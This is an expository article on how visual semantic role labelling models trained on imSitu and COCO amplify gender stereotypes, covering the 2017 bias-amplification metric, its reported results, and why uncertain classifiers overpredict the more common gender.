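# Gender stereotypes amplified by visual semantic role labelling models under high uncertainty

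## Visual semantic role labelling and the gender labels in its data

Visual semantic role labelling is a computer vision task in which a model names the main activity in a photograph and identifies who or what plays each role in it. The task is based on semantic role labelling in linguistics, which matches a verb to its arguments in a sentence. One role is the agent, who performs the activity. Agents are often people, and the usual labels for people include "man" and "woman", so a model trained on the task also learns which activities go with which gender in its training photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that such models paired women and men with stereotypical activities more often than the training labels did. This effect is called bias amplification.

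### One photograph of cooking

*Situation Recognition* (Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi, 2016) introduced visual semantic role labelling under the name "situation recognition", which many later papers still use. In one of its examples, a cooking scene, the agent is a woman, the food is a vegetable, the container is a pan, the tool is a spoon, the heat source is an oven and the place is a kitchen.

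Every verb has its own fixed list of one to six roles. For example, cooking has a food and a container, and spraying has a substance and a destination. The roles come from FrameNet, a lexicon in which linguists paired English verbs with the roles that participants can play. The nouns that fill these roles come from WordNet, a database that sorts words by sense. A situation $S = (v, \{(e, n_e)\})$ consists of a verb $v$ and, for each of its roles $e$, exactly one noun $n_e$ or an empty value if the value is unknown or does not apply.

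### The imSitu images

Nearly all of this work uses imSitu, a dataset of 126,102 images and 504 verbs that Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi built for the same paper. They began with 9,683 candidate verbs and asked trusted annotators to remove any that a photograph cannot reliably show, such as "presuming". That left 1,053. Students then searched for three example images of each remaining verb, which reduced the number to 580. The researchers dropped some more because of the cost of finding enough pictures.

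To collect images, they searched Google Images for phrases containing each verb. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, kept the results that showed the activity, on average 6.6% of them. Three workers then filled in the roles for each image, choosing from about 80,000 WordNet senses. At least two of the three chose exactly the same sense for 76.8% of roles. Each verb has 200 to 400 images, and the collection is split into 75,702 images for training, 25,200 for development and 25,200 for testing.

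An image gets its gender label when a worker enters "woman" or "man" in the agent slot. Many imSitu verbs (rearing, wagging) mostly describe animals, so Zhao and colleagues dropped them, leaving 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) followed the same set-up in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* and also left out images whose labels give no gender.

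### The baseline predictor, step by step

Both of these gender studies use the conditional random field (CRF) role labeller that came with imSitu. The CRF scores the activity and its role fillers together and turns the total into a probability.

It starts from the image. A convolutional neural network called VGG, which had already learned to recognise objects on the ImageNet collection, reduces image $i$ to a list of 1,024 numbers, the features $f_i$. The model then computes a positive score, called a potential, for each verb and for each triple of verb, role and noun. "Cooking" has a potential, and so do "cooking, tool, spatula" and "cooking, agent, woman". Each item $x$ has its own weights $w_x$ and its own offset $b_x$:

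$$\psi(x,i) = \exp\left(w_x^{\top} f_i + b_x\right)$$

To score a whole situation, the model multiplies the potential of the verb by the potentials of all the filled roles:

$$p(S \mid i) \propto \psi(v,i) \prod_{(e,n_e)} \psi(v,e,n_e,i)$$

Jia and colleagues write the product in logarithms, as a sum of one score for the activity and one for each role. Dividing the product by its total over all possible situations gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities the model assigns to every possible label given the image. Computing the total takes little computation because, once the verb is fixed, the program can sum over the nouns one role at a time. The model outputs its top prediction, the situation with the highest probability.

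Training adjusts the weights, along with VGG, to make the annotated situations probable. Since three workers labelled each image and do not always agree, the objective rewards the model for assigning probability to at least one of the three annotations.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a cooking photograph that gives little visual evidence of the spatula in it. A model can still name the tool because spatulas are common in cooking. It learns this through the potentials, which all images of cooking share. If the pixels contain almost no information about the tool, $w_x^{\top} f_i$ does little to distinguish one photograph's tool from another's, and training pushes the scores towards values that reproduce how often each tool appears with cooking. Suppose the three candidate tools have scores of 2 for spatula, 1.5 for spoon and 0 for knife (invented numbers). Their probabilities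 given cooking are then about 57%, 35% and 8%. The model outputs only "spatula", which omits the 43% probability it assigned to the other tools.

No term in the formula links the tool to the agent directly, so apart from the image features they share, they affect each other only through the verb. A pan and a spatula raise the total score for cooking, and once cooking has the highest score, the model favours the nouns that often appeared with it in training, in every slot. This applies to "woman" and "man" in the agent slot just as it does to "spatula" and "spoon" in the tool slot.

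Borrowing context in this way improves accuracy. Yatskar and colleagues report that on the imSitu test set, the CRF names an object in the image correctly 72.7% of the time, against 64.1% for a classifier that only detects objects. The gain for activities is much smaller, 32.3% against 31.1%. A designer therefore cannot simply discard the correlations, because they are a large part of why the model names objects correctly.

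The probabilities can be trusted to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives "woman" 70% on a thousand images, about seven hundred of them should show a woman. The gender studies mostly measure calibration over whole sets of images, and compare the share of men among a verb's predicted agents with the share in the training data. Jia and colleagues point out that the two shares should ideally match in the posterior distribution, since the CRF learns by maximum likelihood, which fits the model's probabilities to the observed labels.

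### Rare combinations and overlapping verbs

The model often has few training examples of what it must predict, because a person can carry almost anything and no training set will show every case. imSitu contains 205,095 distinct filled-in frames, but only 21,505 of them occur three times or more. Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *Commonly Uncommon*, call this scarcity semantic sparsity. They count a role–noun pair as uncommon when it has fewer than ten training examples, and find that 35% of the development images contain at least one such pair.

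The baseline CRF does far worse on images with a rare pair. Its verb accuracy falls from 32.3% on all development images to 19.9%, its accuracy on role nouns from 24.6% to 11.7%, and the share of frames with every noun right from 14.3% to 2.9%. Verb accuracy falls even though none of the verbs is rare, because an unusual participant changes how the activity looks. In the paper's example, a sleeping horse looks very different from a sleeping person.

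The design of the potentials makes the sparsity problem worse. Each triple has its own weights, so the CRF has to fit about a thousand numbers for "carrying, item, jar" from perhaps a handful of pictures, and it cannot directly use what it has learned about jars in other roles. Scores fitted to so few examples probably separate the right answer from the alternatives only weakly, which leaves the posterior spread over several situations or leaning towards the frequent ones. Gender nouns have many examples, and "man", the most frequent noun in imSitu, appears in 44.6% of all roles. Sparsity instead makes the rest of the scene uncertain, and with it the verb on which the agent's score depends.

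Yatskar and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each noun one short vector that all roles share, and by adding five million images from web searches. Verb accuracy on the full test set rose from 32.3% to 34.1%, and noun accuracy from 24.6% to 26.5%. On the rare test images, the accuracy of the top verb guess did not improve (20.3%, against 20.6% before), although the right verb appeared among the first five guesses a little more often.

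A second reason for a divided posterior lies more in the labels than in the model. imSitu labels each image only with the verb used in the search that found it, though several verbs may fit. In *The Demon is in Ambiguity*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) had annotators review all 25,200 test images with a ranked list of candidate verbs, and the annotators accepted an average of 4.74 verbs per image. "Crying" and "weeping", for example, are separate classes, so a model that splits its probability between them can be marked wrong even though it has recognised the activity well enough. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025) grouped verbs by visual sense with the help of multimodal language models and found a similar number, about four senses per image.

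### Accuracy, then and now

The CRF in the 2017 gender study reached 24.1% top-1 role accuracy on the test images, and Jia and colleagues report 23.2% for theirs. A noun counts as correct only if the model also predicted the right verb. When Yatskar and colleagues supplied the true verb, the CRF filled 65.7% of roles correctly on the full dataset, so most of the errors come from misidentifying the activity.

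Later role labellers have roughly doubled these scores. The table gives per cent accuracy on the test set for all 504 verbs. The first row comes from *Commonly Uncommon*, and the others from *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations* (Pruss, Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2025).

| Role labeller | Verb | Role noun | All nouns in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF (2016) | 32.3 | 24.6 | 14.2 |
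| SituFormer (2022) | 44.2 | 35.2 | 21.9 |
| CoFormer (2022) | 44.7 | 36.0 | 22.2 |
| ClipSitu (2024) | 58.2 | 47.2 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned BLIP-2 (2025) | 58.9 | 51.1 | 31.6 |

SituFormer and CoFormer replaced the CRF with transformers, networks that relate all parts of an input to one another. CLIP, a model trained on many millions of image-text pairs, brought a larger improvement. *ClipSitu* (Roy, Verma and Fernando, 2024) left CLIP unchanged and trained smaller networks on its outputs. The first predicts the verb from the image. The second takes that verb and one of its roles, weighs each patch of the image by its relevance to them, and predicts the noun. Accuracy depends heavily on the version of CLIP used. Lin and colleagues used one of the smaller image encoders and got 48.6% on verbs.

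Pruss and colleagues instead used BLIP-2, which joins an image encoder to a language model. They fine-tuned the language model to write the situation as a line of text, with the verb first and then each role with its noun. Each word depends on the words before it, so an agent named early in the line can directly influence which tool is named after it, unlike in the CRF.

Verb prediction is still the main limit on accuracy. In the *Supplementary Material* of Roy, Verma and Fernando (2024), ClipSitu fills 78.5% of roles correctly when it is given the true verb and 47.2% when it has to predict the verb itself.

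General multimodal models do worse than these specialists when they get no training on imSitu. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.2 to name the verb. Exact-match accuracy ranged from 7.4% to 25.3%, depending on the model and whether the prompt listed the 504 verbs, while a classifier trained on Llama's image features reached 56.0%. Part of this gap arises because each image is labelled with only one verb. When any verb in a fitting sense group counted as correct, GPT-4o mini with the list rose from 17.3% to 39.2%, and the trained classifier from 56.0% to 72.1%. The prompted models all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best systems of late 2026 would do. *From Semantics, Scene to Instance-awareness* (Cai, Liu and Liu, 2025) also describes multimodal language models as struggling with the harder, grounded version of the task, in which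 the model must also draw a box around each participant.

Higher accuracy does not show how a labeller handles gender. The benchmark scores above are based on correct verbs and nouns, with no separate results for women and men. Zhao and colleagues also left open whether other kinds of predictor amplify bias more or less than the CRF.

### A companion task: objects in COCO

The 2017 study added a second task, on MS-COCO, to check whether the effect was limited to imSitu. MS-COCO is a standard object-detection dataset with 80 object types. In this task, the model has to list the objects in an image and give the person's gender.

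COCO has a category for people but none for men or women, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the five captions that come with each image. If any caption contained the word "man" or "woman", the image got that label. They removed images whose captions mentioned both. An image whose captions mention only "a surfer" gets no gender label. They also discarded objects that appeared with a man or a woman fewer than 100 times in training, which left 66 objects.

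The model is again a CRF, this time with features from a ResNet-50 network:

$$p(y \mid i) \propto \psi(g,i)\prod_{c \in y}\psi(g,c,i)$$

Here $g$ is the gender and $c$ runs over the objects in the image. Gender has the central place that the verb has in imSitu, because every object's score depends on it and the objects connect to each other only through it. The model has a mean average precision (precision averaged across the object categories) of 45.4% on the test images. This figure is not comparable with the role accuracies above.

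### How skewed the two datasets are

For each verb, the bias score towards men is the number of images with a man as agent, divided by the number with either a man or a woman as agent. A score of 0.5 means men and women are agents equally often. In the imSitu training set, cooking scores about 0.33, so about two out of three cooks are women.

Zhao and colleagues found that 64.6% of the 212 verbs favour men. Those verbs have an average score of 0.707, or about 2.4 men for every woman, though the paper rounds this to 3 to 1. Of all the verbs, 46.95% have a score of at least 0.7 towards one gender. Driving, shooting and coaching lean heavily towards men, and shopping, microwaving and washing lean heavily towards women.

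Men predominate with a larger share of COCO's objects, 86.6%, but the average score is slightly lower, at 0.65, and 37.9% of objects score at least 0.7 towards men. Snowboards, boats and tennis rackets are skewed towards men, and knives, forks and spoons towards women.

These shares measure which pictures a search engine returned and workers kept, not who actually cooks or drives. The search may have added to the skew in imSitu. Yatskar and colleagues built their search phrases from frequent word combinations in a corpus of books, and some phrases included a subject for the verb. If that subject was "man" or "woman", the query already specified a gender.

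### What the gender labels record

The gender labels have only two values and record how annotators perceived the people in the photographs. Nobody asked those people their gender. Zhao and colleagues note in a footnote that they use a gender binary "as perceived by annotators", and they think a system in real use would need a finer analysis. Jia and colleagues also name binary gender as a limitation of their data. Someone who is neither a man nor a woman is either mislabelled or left out of these statistics.

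The instructions to the imSitu workers conflict on this point. Workers were told to leave out anything they could not reasonably infer from the image, which would favour "person" for a figure seen from behind, but also to choose the most specific word available, which favours "woman" or "man". The agreement statistics do little to show which instruction workers followed. The 76.8% figure covers every kind of role, from tools to places. Yatskar and colleagues also give looser measures that accept near neighbours in WordNet, and the loosest, at 86.5%, treats "girl" and "person" as a match.

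A worker who sees only a pair of hands over a stove may use the kitchen to decide the person's gender, much as a model would. The dataset stores that label in the same form as one given to a clearly visible face. Captions have the same weakness. Some of the stereotype in the training data may therefore come from the labelling, in the images where the person is hardest to make out, and one cannot tell how much from the counts of men and women.

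## How amplification was first scored, and what the 2017 study found

The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, in *Sexist and racist AI can result in wrongful arrests, fewer job opportunities*, traces the 2017 study to a test of a model that labelled images from the web. Jieyu Zhao noticed that the model kept labelling people in kitchens as women, even when the photographs showed men. Most cooks in such data are women, so a model that only reproduced the proportions of its data would also output mostly women. Zhao wanted to know whether the model exaggerated the skew, but there was not yet a way to measure this. It required scoring the skew in the data and in the predictions the same way.

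*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) calls Zhao and colleagues' metric the first to measure bias amplification in machine learning models. The paper that introduced the metric won the best long paper award at EMNLP 2017, a leading natural language processing conference.

### The bias score and the mean

Let $o$ be an output such as the verb "cooking", let $g$ be a gender, and let $c(o,g)$ be the number of images that carry both labels. In these symbols, the bias score described earlier, for either gender, is:

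$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} c(o,g')}$$

$G$ is the set of groups, here man and woman.

Zhao and colleagues compute this score twice. The first version, $b^*(o,g)$, uses the annotators' labels in the training set. The second, $\tilde{b}(o,g)$, uses the model's top predictions on images it did not train on. An activity is skewed towards a gender if $b^*(o,g)$ exceeds $1/|G|$, which is 0.5 for two groups. If $\tilde{b}(o,g)$ is higher still, the model has amplified the skew. The mean bias amplification averages the differences:

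$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde{b}(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

With two genders, each verb that is not exactly balanced enters the double sum once, with the share of the gender it leans towards. Dividing by $|O|$, the number of verbs, gives an average. A term is positive if the predictions are more skewed than the data in the same direction, and negative if they are less skewed or have tipped towards the other gender. Positive and negative terms can cancel. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023; a different Zhao) gives an artificial example in which changes of +0.61 and −0.60 average out to almost no amplification.

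Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, write each difference as a change in a conditional probability:

$$P(\hat{A}_g = 1 \mid \hat{T}_o = 1) - P(A_g = 1 \mid T_o = 1)$$

$A_g$ is the gender label, $T_o$ is the activity or object label, and hats mark the model's predictions. No term needs the correct labels of the test images, which they count as an advantage. One can therefore score a model on unannotated photographs, provided they come from the same distribution as the training set. The predicted share covers the images the model labels as cooking, whether or not anyone in them is cooking. A change in the score can thus come from errors about gender or activity.

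### Cooking, 33% and 68%

Men fill 33% of the agent roles for cooking in the imSitu training set, but only 16% in the predictions of the trained CRF. The bias score towards women rises from 0.67 to 0.84, so cooking adds 0.17 to the sum. (Zhao and colleagues also use 0.66 for the training share, which would make the rise 0.18.)

So the predictions contain more than five women for every man. If the images the model labels as cooking have the same ratio of women to men as the training images of cooking, it must be labelling at least half of the male cooks as women. It could also reach 84% by recognising cooking less often when a man does it.

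The study's best-known figures are in its abstract, where Zhao and colleagues write that cooking is "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in the training set, and that the model amplifies this disparity to 68%. Both numbers are the women's share minus the men's share, in percentage points. For the training set, the gap is 67 − 33 = 34, or 33 with the rounded shares of 66% and 33% on the researchers' slides. For the model, it is 84 − 16 = 68.

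Most readers will take "33% more likely" as a ratio of 1.33 to 1, as later accounts did. The South China Morning Post reported "33 per cent more women than men" in the training images. An undated University of Virginia article describes women as "33 percent more likely" to appear in the cooking photos and "68 percent more likely" according to the model. If the ratio reading were right, women would make up 57% of the cooks in the data and 63% in the predictions, a rise of only 6 points. The actual rise is 17 points, so the misreading greatly understates the amplification.

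The gap also changes by twice as much as the share, because every point that women gain is a point that men lose. "The disparity doubled" and "the bias score rose by 0.17" therefore describe the same change. All the averages below use the share's scale.

### Results on both datasets

The table collects the results that Zhao and colleagues obtained before they applied the correction proposed in the same paper.

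| | imSitu verbs | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verbs or objects | 212 | 66 |
| Mean amplification, development images | 0.050 | 0.036 (text) or 0.032 (table) |
| Mean amplification, test images | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Share amplified, development images | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Mean amplification where training skew exceeds 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| More than 0.05 from the training share, development images | 154 | 40 |
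| More than 0.05 from the training share, test images | 149 | 38 |

An average of 0.050 means a verb with 70% men in the training data would typically have about 75% in the predictions. Amplification for cooking and the other verbs the paper picks out is well above this average. For tuning, the men's share rose from 0.878 in training to 1 in the predictions. For serving, it fell from 0.402 to 0.122, so the women's share rose from 0.598 to 0.878.

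The more skewed a verb was initially, the more its skew tended to grow. Verbs skewed beyond 0.7 in either direction rose by 0.072 on average. They make up 46.95% of all the verbs, so the rest must have averaged only about 0.03. The strongly skewed verbs rose more even though they had less room to rise. The score cannot exceed 1, so tuning, for example, could not have risen by more than 0.122. There were exceptions, such as serving, which started close to balance but moved by 0.28, more than cooking or tuning.

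The paper counts 45.75% of the 212 verbs, or 97, as amplified. To produce a mean of 0.050, those verbs must have risen by about 0.11 or more on average, since the others did not rise. The 0.05 margin applies to both rises and falls, and 154 verbs (73%) were outside it, so at least 57 must have moved by more than 0.05 against their original skew. However, the slides for Zhao and colleagues' conference talk put the amplified share at 69% of verbs and 73% of objects, without explaining the difference from the paper. With 69%, as few as 8 verbs could have clearly moved against their skew. The mean is the same in the paper and the slides, so it is safer to rely on than the share of verbs amplified.

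Some of the shifts for single verbs are due to chance. imSitu has about 50 development images per verb, and a share estimated from 50 images has a standard error of roughly 0.07. By a rough calculation, even a model that labelled every image correctly would miss the 0.05 margin for perhaps four verbs in ten, because the development images differ slightly from the training images. The shifts of 0.17 for cooking and 0.28 for serving are probably too large to be due to chance.

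Chance affects the mean much less, because random rises and falls largely cancel over 212 verbs. The standard error of the mean is only about 0.005, a tenth of the amplification found. The drop from 0.050 on the development images to 0.042 on the test images is about the size expected from sampling. However, Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals and describe a single trained model for each task. Wang and Russakovsky recommend such intervals because retraining a model from a different random start can noticeably change its fairness scores while hardly changing its accuracy.

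COCO objects show the same pattern as the verbs. Bias rose by an average of 0.081 for objects skewed beyond 0.7, and the same arithmetic as for the verbs gives an average of 0.01 or less for the other objects, so nearly all of the amplification came from objects that were already strongly skewed. Keyboards and computer mice each shifted towards men by more than 0.1. Wang and Russakovsky recomputed the keyboard figure from the 2017 team's released predictions and found that the men's share rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Knives, forks and spoons leaned towards women in the data and did so more strongly in the predictions.

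The two COCO development figures, 0.036 in the running text and 0.032 in the results table, should be the same number, but Zhao and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Parts of the text may come from an earlier version of the analysis with 67 objects instead of 66. Neither 65.67% nor the 86.6% of objects that favour men is a possible share of 66 objects, but both fit 67 (44 and 58 objects). The extra object would have had to shift by about 0.3 to account for the whole difference, which is possible but very large. The discrepancy matters little. Wang and Russakovsky also report the test figure of 0.040 from the released predictions, and it is higher than either development figure.

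On the test images, amplification is almost the same for the two tasks, at 0.042 for naming activities (imSitu) and 0.040 for naming objects. The larger gap on the development images is therefore not good evidence that naming activities amplifies bias more.

### What the study did not test

The models for both tasks used a conditional random field (CRF), which scored gender together with the activity or objects. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this joint scoring caused the amplification. They argue in their slides that a model needs some mechanism to capture correlations between labels, and that the same mechanism can amplify gender bias.

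The 2017 study did not test whether scoring gender and activity jointly was the main cause of the amplification. That would have required a comparison model that predicts the two separately from the same image features. If such a model amplified bias just as much, joint scoring could not be the main cause. The study therefore shows that these CRFs amplified bias, but not whether a simpler classifier would have done the same.

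The 2017 results are also based only on the model's top predictions. If the model gives "woman" 60% and "man" 40% for a cooking photograph, the prediction counts as "woman", just as it would if the model were 99% sure. The results therefore don't show whether the probabilities were already more skewed than the data or whether the extra skew appeared only when the model had to choose one label.

Zhao and colleagues also did not test whether amplification increases with uncertainty, because they did not compare amplification between images grouped by how visible the person was or by how confident the model was. They conclude that structured models can be right "even with very little underlying evidence", as with the barely visible spatula in the cooking photograph. A natural inference is that the model also relies on the stereotype when the person is barely visible.

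An overall score cannot be used to determine whether amplification comes from poor visibility. Suppose 33 of 100 photographs of cooks show men, and the person is clearly visible in half of the photographs of each gender. If the model labels every clear photograph correctly and labels everyone else a woman, it will label 16 or 17 people as men. It will produce the same total if it labels all the women correctly but mislabels half of the men, however clearly they appear. Both patterns are consistent with the CRF's 16% for cooking, but only the first depends on poor visibility. Wang and Russakovsky later varied visibility directly by masking the person in the photographs, and the 2017 score rose as the visual cues to gender disappeared.

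## Why an unsure model picks the more common gender

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses an example with pictures from imSitu to show how a model can exaggerate a skew without misreading the images. Suppose a set of photographs shows women in hospital clothing, and nothing in them reveals whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the photographs are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". If the model must name one occupation per picture, it will be right most often by calling every woman a nurse, which leaves no doctors in its predictions.

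The model could instead sample, which means drawing each label at random in the training proportions. It still couldn't tell which women are the doctors, but about a third of its labels would be "doctor", so the training ratio would be preserved.

### What it costs to keep the ratio

The same choice arises when a photograph of someone cooking doesn't show the cook's gender. Women are 67% of the cooks in imSitu's training set, so a model that always answers "woman" is right 67% of the time. A model that instead samples its answers in the training set's ratio is right when it draws "woman" for a woman (0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449) or "man" for a man (0.33 × 0.33 = 0.109), or about 56% of the time in total. Keeping the ratio therefore lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points.

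The two rules also make different errors. Among 100 hidden cooks, the majority rule makes 33 errors, all of them men labelled as women. Sampling makes about 44 errors, split evenly between men labelled as women and women labelled as men, so the totals stay at 67 women and 33 men.

A compromise between the rules doesn't help accuracy. If a fraction $p$ of the cooks are women and the model answers "woman" at random for a fraction $q$ of the images, its expected accuracy is

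$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-p) + q(2p-1)$$

Expected accuracy rises linearly with $q$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so $q = 1$ is the most accurate choice, however small the majority. With 51% women, the most accurate rule labels everyone a woman. Compared with sampling labels at the 51% rate, this rule gains about one point of accuracy and raises the women's share by 49 points. Zhao and colleagues describe the same behaviour in two-class problems with unbalanced labels, where a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to predict the majority every time.

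A model can amplify a stereotype even when its probabilities are accurate. A CRF that gives "woman" 67% for every hidden cook is perfectly calibrated on those images, yet its top prediction is "woman" each time. Taori and Hashimoto show formally that if a model's probabilities are within a distance $\delta$ of the true ones, labels sampled from them keep the share of women within $\delta$ of its true value. This guarantee doesn't extend to top predictions. All of the amplification could therefore arise in the last step, when the model turns its probabilities into a single label.

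### When the image gives some evidence

Most photographs are neither perfectly clear nor completely uninformative. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate classifier overpredicts the common class when the evidence is partial. They treat a problem with two classes, which here can be the women and men in photographs of cooking. Two quantities determine the result:

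- $p^*$, the prior, is the true share of the more common class. For women among cooks it is 0.67.
- $D$, the Mahalanobis distance, is the gap between the average features of the two classes, measured against the spread within each class. A large $D$ means that women and men look very different to the model.

If the two genders were equally common, the best classifier would be right 84% of the time at $D = 2$, 69% at $D = 1$ and 60% at $D = 0.5$.

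To see where the formula comes from, imagine that the classifier combines all the features of an image into one score. Scale the scores so that they have a standard deviation of 1 within each gender, with men centred on $-D/2$ and women on $D/2$. With equal numbers of each, the classifier would put its cut-off at 0 and call everyone above it a woman. Because women are more common, the most accurate cut-off is lower:

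$$\beta = -\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

The logarithm measures the skew, and dividing by $D$ moves the cut-off further as the evidence gets weaker. Proposition 1 of the paper then gives the amplification, meaning the predicted share of the common class minus its true share:

$$B = 1 - p^* - (1-p^*)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p^*\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The first $\Phi$ is the proportion of men who score below the cut-off and are correctly labelled "man". The second is the proportion of women who score below it and are wrongly labelled "man". Weighted by the proportions of men and women, they add up to the share of all images labelled "man". The remaining images are labelled "woman", and subtracting $p^*$ from their share gives the amplification. If the classifier recognises the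 activity correctly, this equals the difference in bias scores that Zhao and colleagues compute for a single verb.

For cooking with $D = 1$, the cut-off $\beta$ is −0.71. The average man scores −0.5, which is above the cut-off, so the classifier labels him "woman". Only 42% of men and 11% of women score below the cut-off, so the classifier labels 0.33 × 0.42 + 0.67 × 0.11, or about 21%, of the images "man" and 79% "woman". The table gives the results for other values of $D$, all with $p^* = 0.67$.

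| $D$ | Share labelled women | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 91% | 74% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 89% | 42% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 91% | 28% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 95% | 12% | 68% |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 67% |

As the evidence weakens, the classifier makes nearly all of its extra errors on men. It labels women correctly about nine times in ten throughout, while its accuracy on men drops from 74% to zero. At $D = 0.5$, it is only one percentage point more accurate than if it ignored the image.

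The CRF's predictions for cooking were 84% women, which matches the row for $D = 0.75$. The earlier mix of clearly visible and hidden cooks gives the same share, so the match doesn't show that $D$ was 0.75. The classifier would get the gender right for 84% of cooks in that mix, but for only 70% if $D$ were 0.75, so we would need its accuracy on gender to tell the two cases apart.

Amplification also depends on the initial skew. With equal numbers of women and men, $\beta$ is zero and the formula gives no amplification, however weak the evidence. At $D = 1$, amplification is 0.08 for a prior of 0.6, 0.13 for 0.7 and 0.14 for 0.8, then falls to 0.09 for 0.9, where the share can rise by at most 0.1. This fits the 2017 finding that strongly skewed verbs showed more amplification than the others.

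### The check on real data

The formula assumes that there are exactly two classes and that training has found the best possible classifier. It also assumes that the features follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, are independent of each other within a class, and each have the same spread in both classes. Under these assumptions the best classifier is Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple method that Leino and colleagues ran on four public datasets. The last column below applies Proposition 1 to their values of $p^*$ and $D$.

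| Dataset | $p^*$ | $D$ | Measured amplification | Amplification from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.56 | 1.87 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Breast cancer | 0.63 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Drug consumption | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The results roughly agree with the theory, with amplification largest for drug consumption, which has the strongest skew and the weakest evidence, and small where the classes are well separated. However, Leino and colleagues chose datasets that roughly satisfied the independence assumption and on which naive Bayes beat logistic regression, another standard classifier. Even these datasets don't fit the assumptions exactly. At $D = 1.81$ the assumptions imply an accuracy of about 83% on the breast cancer data, but the classifier reached 94.2%. None of the four datasets consists of photographs or has gender as the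 label to predict, so the table supports the general mechanism but not any particular number for imSitu.

### Is this bias unavoidable?

Leino and colleagues call this part of the bias "unavoidable". They argue that if a classifier is already as accurate as the data allow, any change that reduces the amplification must make it less accurate. That is correct, but the bias is unavoidable only if the model has to give every image one of the two labels and accuracy is the only goal.

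A role labeller can answer "person" instead of choosing between "woman" and "man". imSitu includes that noun, and it is a correct answer when the image shows only a cook's hands. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a model that never predicts gender cannot amplify bias in its gender predictions, and they doubt that many applications need such predictions. A system could also report its probabilities (67% woman, 33% man) and leave the decision to the user.

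Even with two labels, the loss of accuracy can be small. In the example with $D = 1$, moving the cut-off from −0.71 to −0.31 brings the predicted share of women back from 79% to 67%. Accuracy falls only from 73.2% to 72.0%, because the classifier was nearly undecided on the images that change label. The loss rises to about 4 points at $D = 0.5$ and approaches 11 points as the evidence disappears. On the COCO predictions from the 2017 study, Wang and Russakovsky cut the amplification from 0.040 to 0.001 by changing only the threshold for gender.

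Wang and Russakovsky also write that bias amplification is "not at odds with accuracy", because a model that makes no errors reproduces the true shares exactly. Leino and colleagues' apparently contradictory finding is also right, but for a different situation. Better evidence, or better use of it, raises accuracy and lowers amplification, as in the table when $D$ goes from 0.5 to 2. Accuracy and lower amplification conflict only once the model has extracted all the information in the image. Real models rarely reach that point, and Leino and colleagues trace another part of the bias to training that gives too much weight to weak features. That part can be removed without losing accuracy.

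### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" can mean that the model is unsure of the person's gender, is unsure of the activity, or has seen too few examples to judge either, and each of these leads to different errors.

When an image shows the activity clearly but not the person, as in a photo of hands over a stove, the model falls back on the share of women among cooks in its training data, and its errors are about gender. This is activity-to-gender amplification, in which the activity or an object sways the guess about gender. Wang and Russakovsky trained models on COCO images with the people intact, covered with noise or fully masked. This kind of amplification rose from 0.027 with intact people to 0.049 with full masks. Nair and colleagues found a similar increase in BLIP, a captioning model. Their score for the effect, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.10 on the original photographs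 to 0.33 when a box hid the whole person.

In the hospital example, the model can identify the person as a woman but cannot identify her occupation. Her gender then serves as evidence about the activity, which produces gender-to-activity amplification. Suppose a model cannot distinguish cooking from grilling in some photographs, both are equally common, and women are 67% of the people cooking and 30% of the people grilling (the grilling figure is invented). For a woman, the probability of cooking is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.30), or 69%. For a man, it is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.70), or 32%. The top prediction is therefore "cooking" for every woman and "grilling" for every man. All the predicted cooks are women, even though the model has identified everyone's gender correctly.

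This kind of uncertainty is common in visual semantic role labelling, because the baseline CRF names the right verb only about a third of the time and many verbs overlap. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested it in a controlled setting without people. They blended pairs of small photographs, one showing the class the model had to name and the other a "group" correlated with that class. They could make either photograph harder to see by changing its weight in the blend.

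When the class photograph was clearer than the group photograph, the model's predictions were less skewed than the data. Amplification started to rise once the group photograph became the clearer of the two, and it turned positive as that photograph became clearer still. By the same reasoning, gender-to-activity amplification in imSitu should be greatest when the person is visible but the activity is ambiguous. Wang and Russakovsky's masking results fit this. As masks hid the people in COCO images, gender-to-activity amplification fell from about zero to slightly below zero, while activity-to-gender amplification rose.

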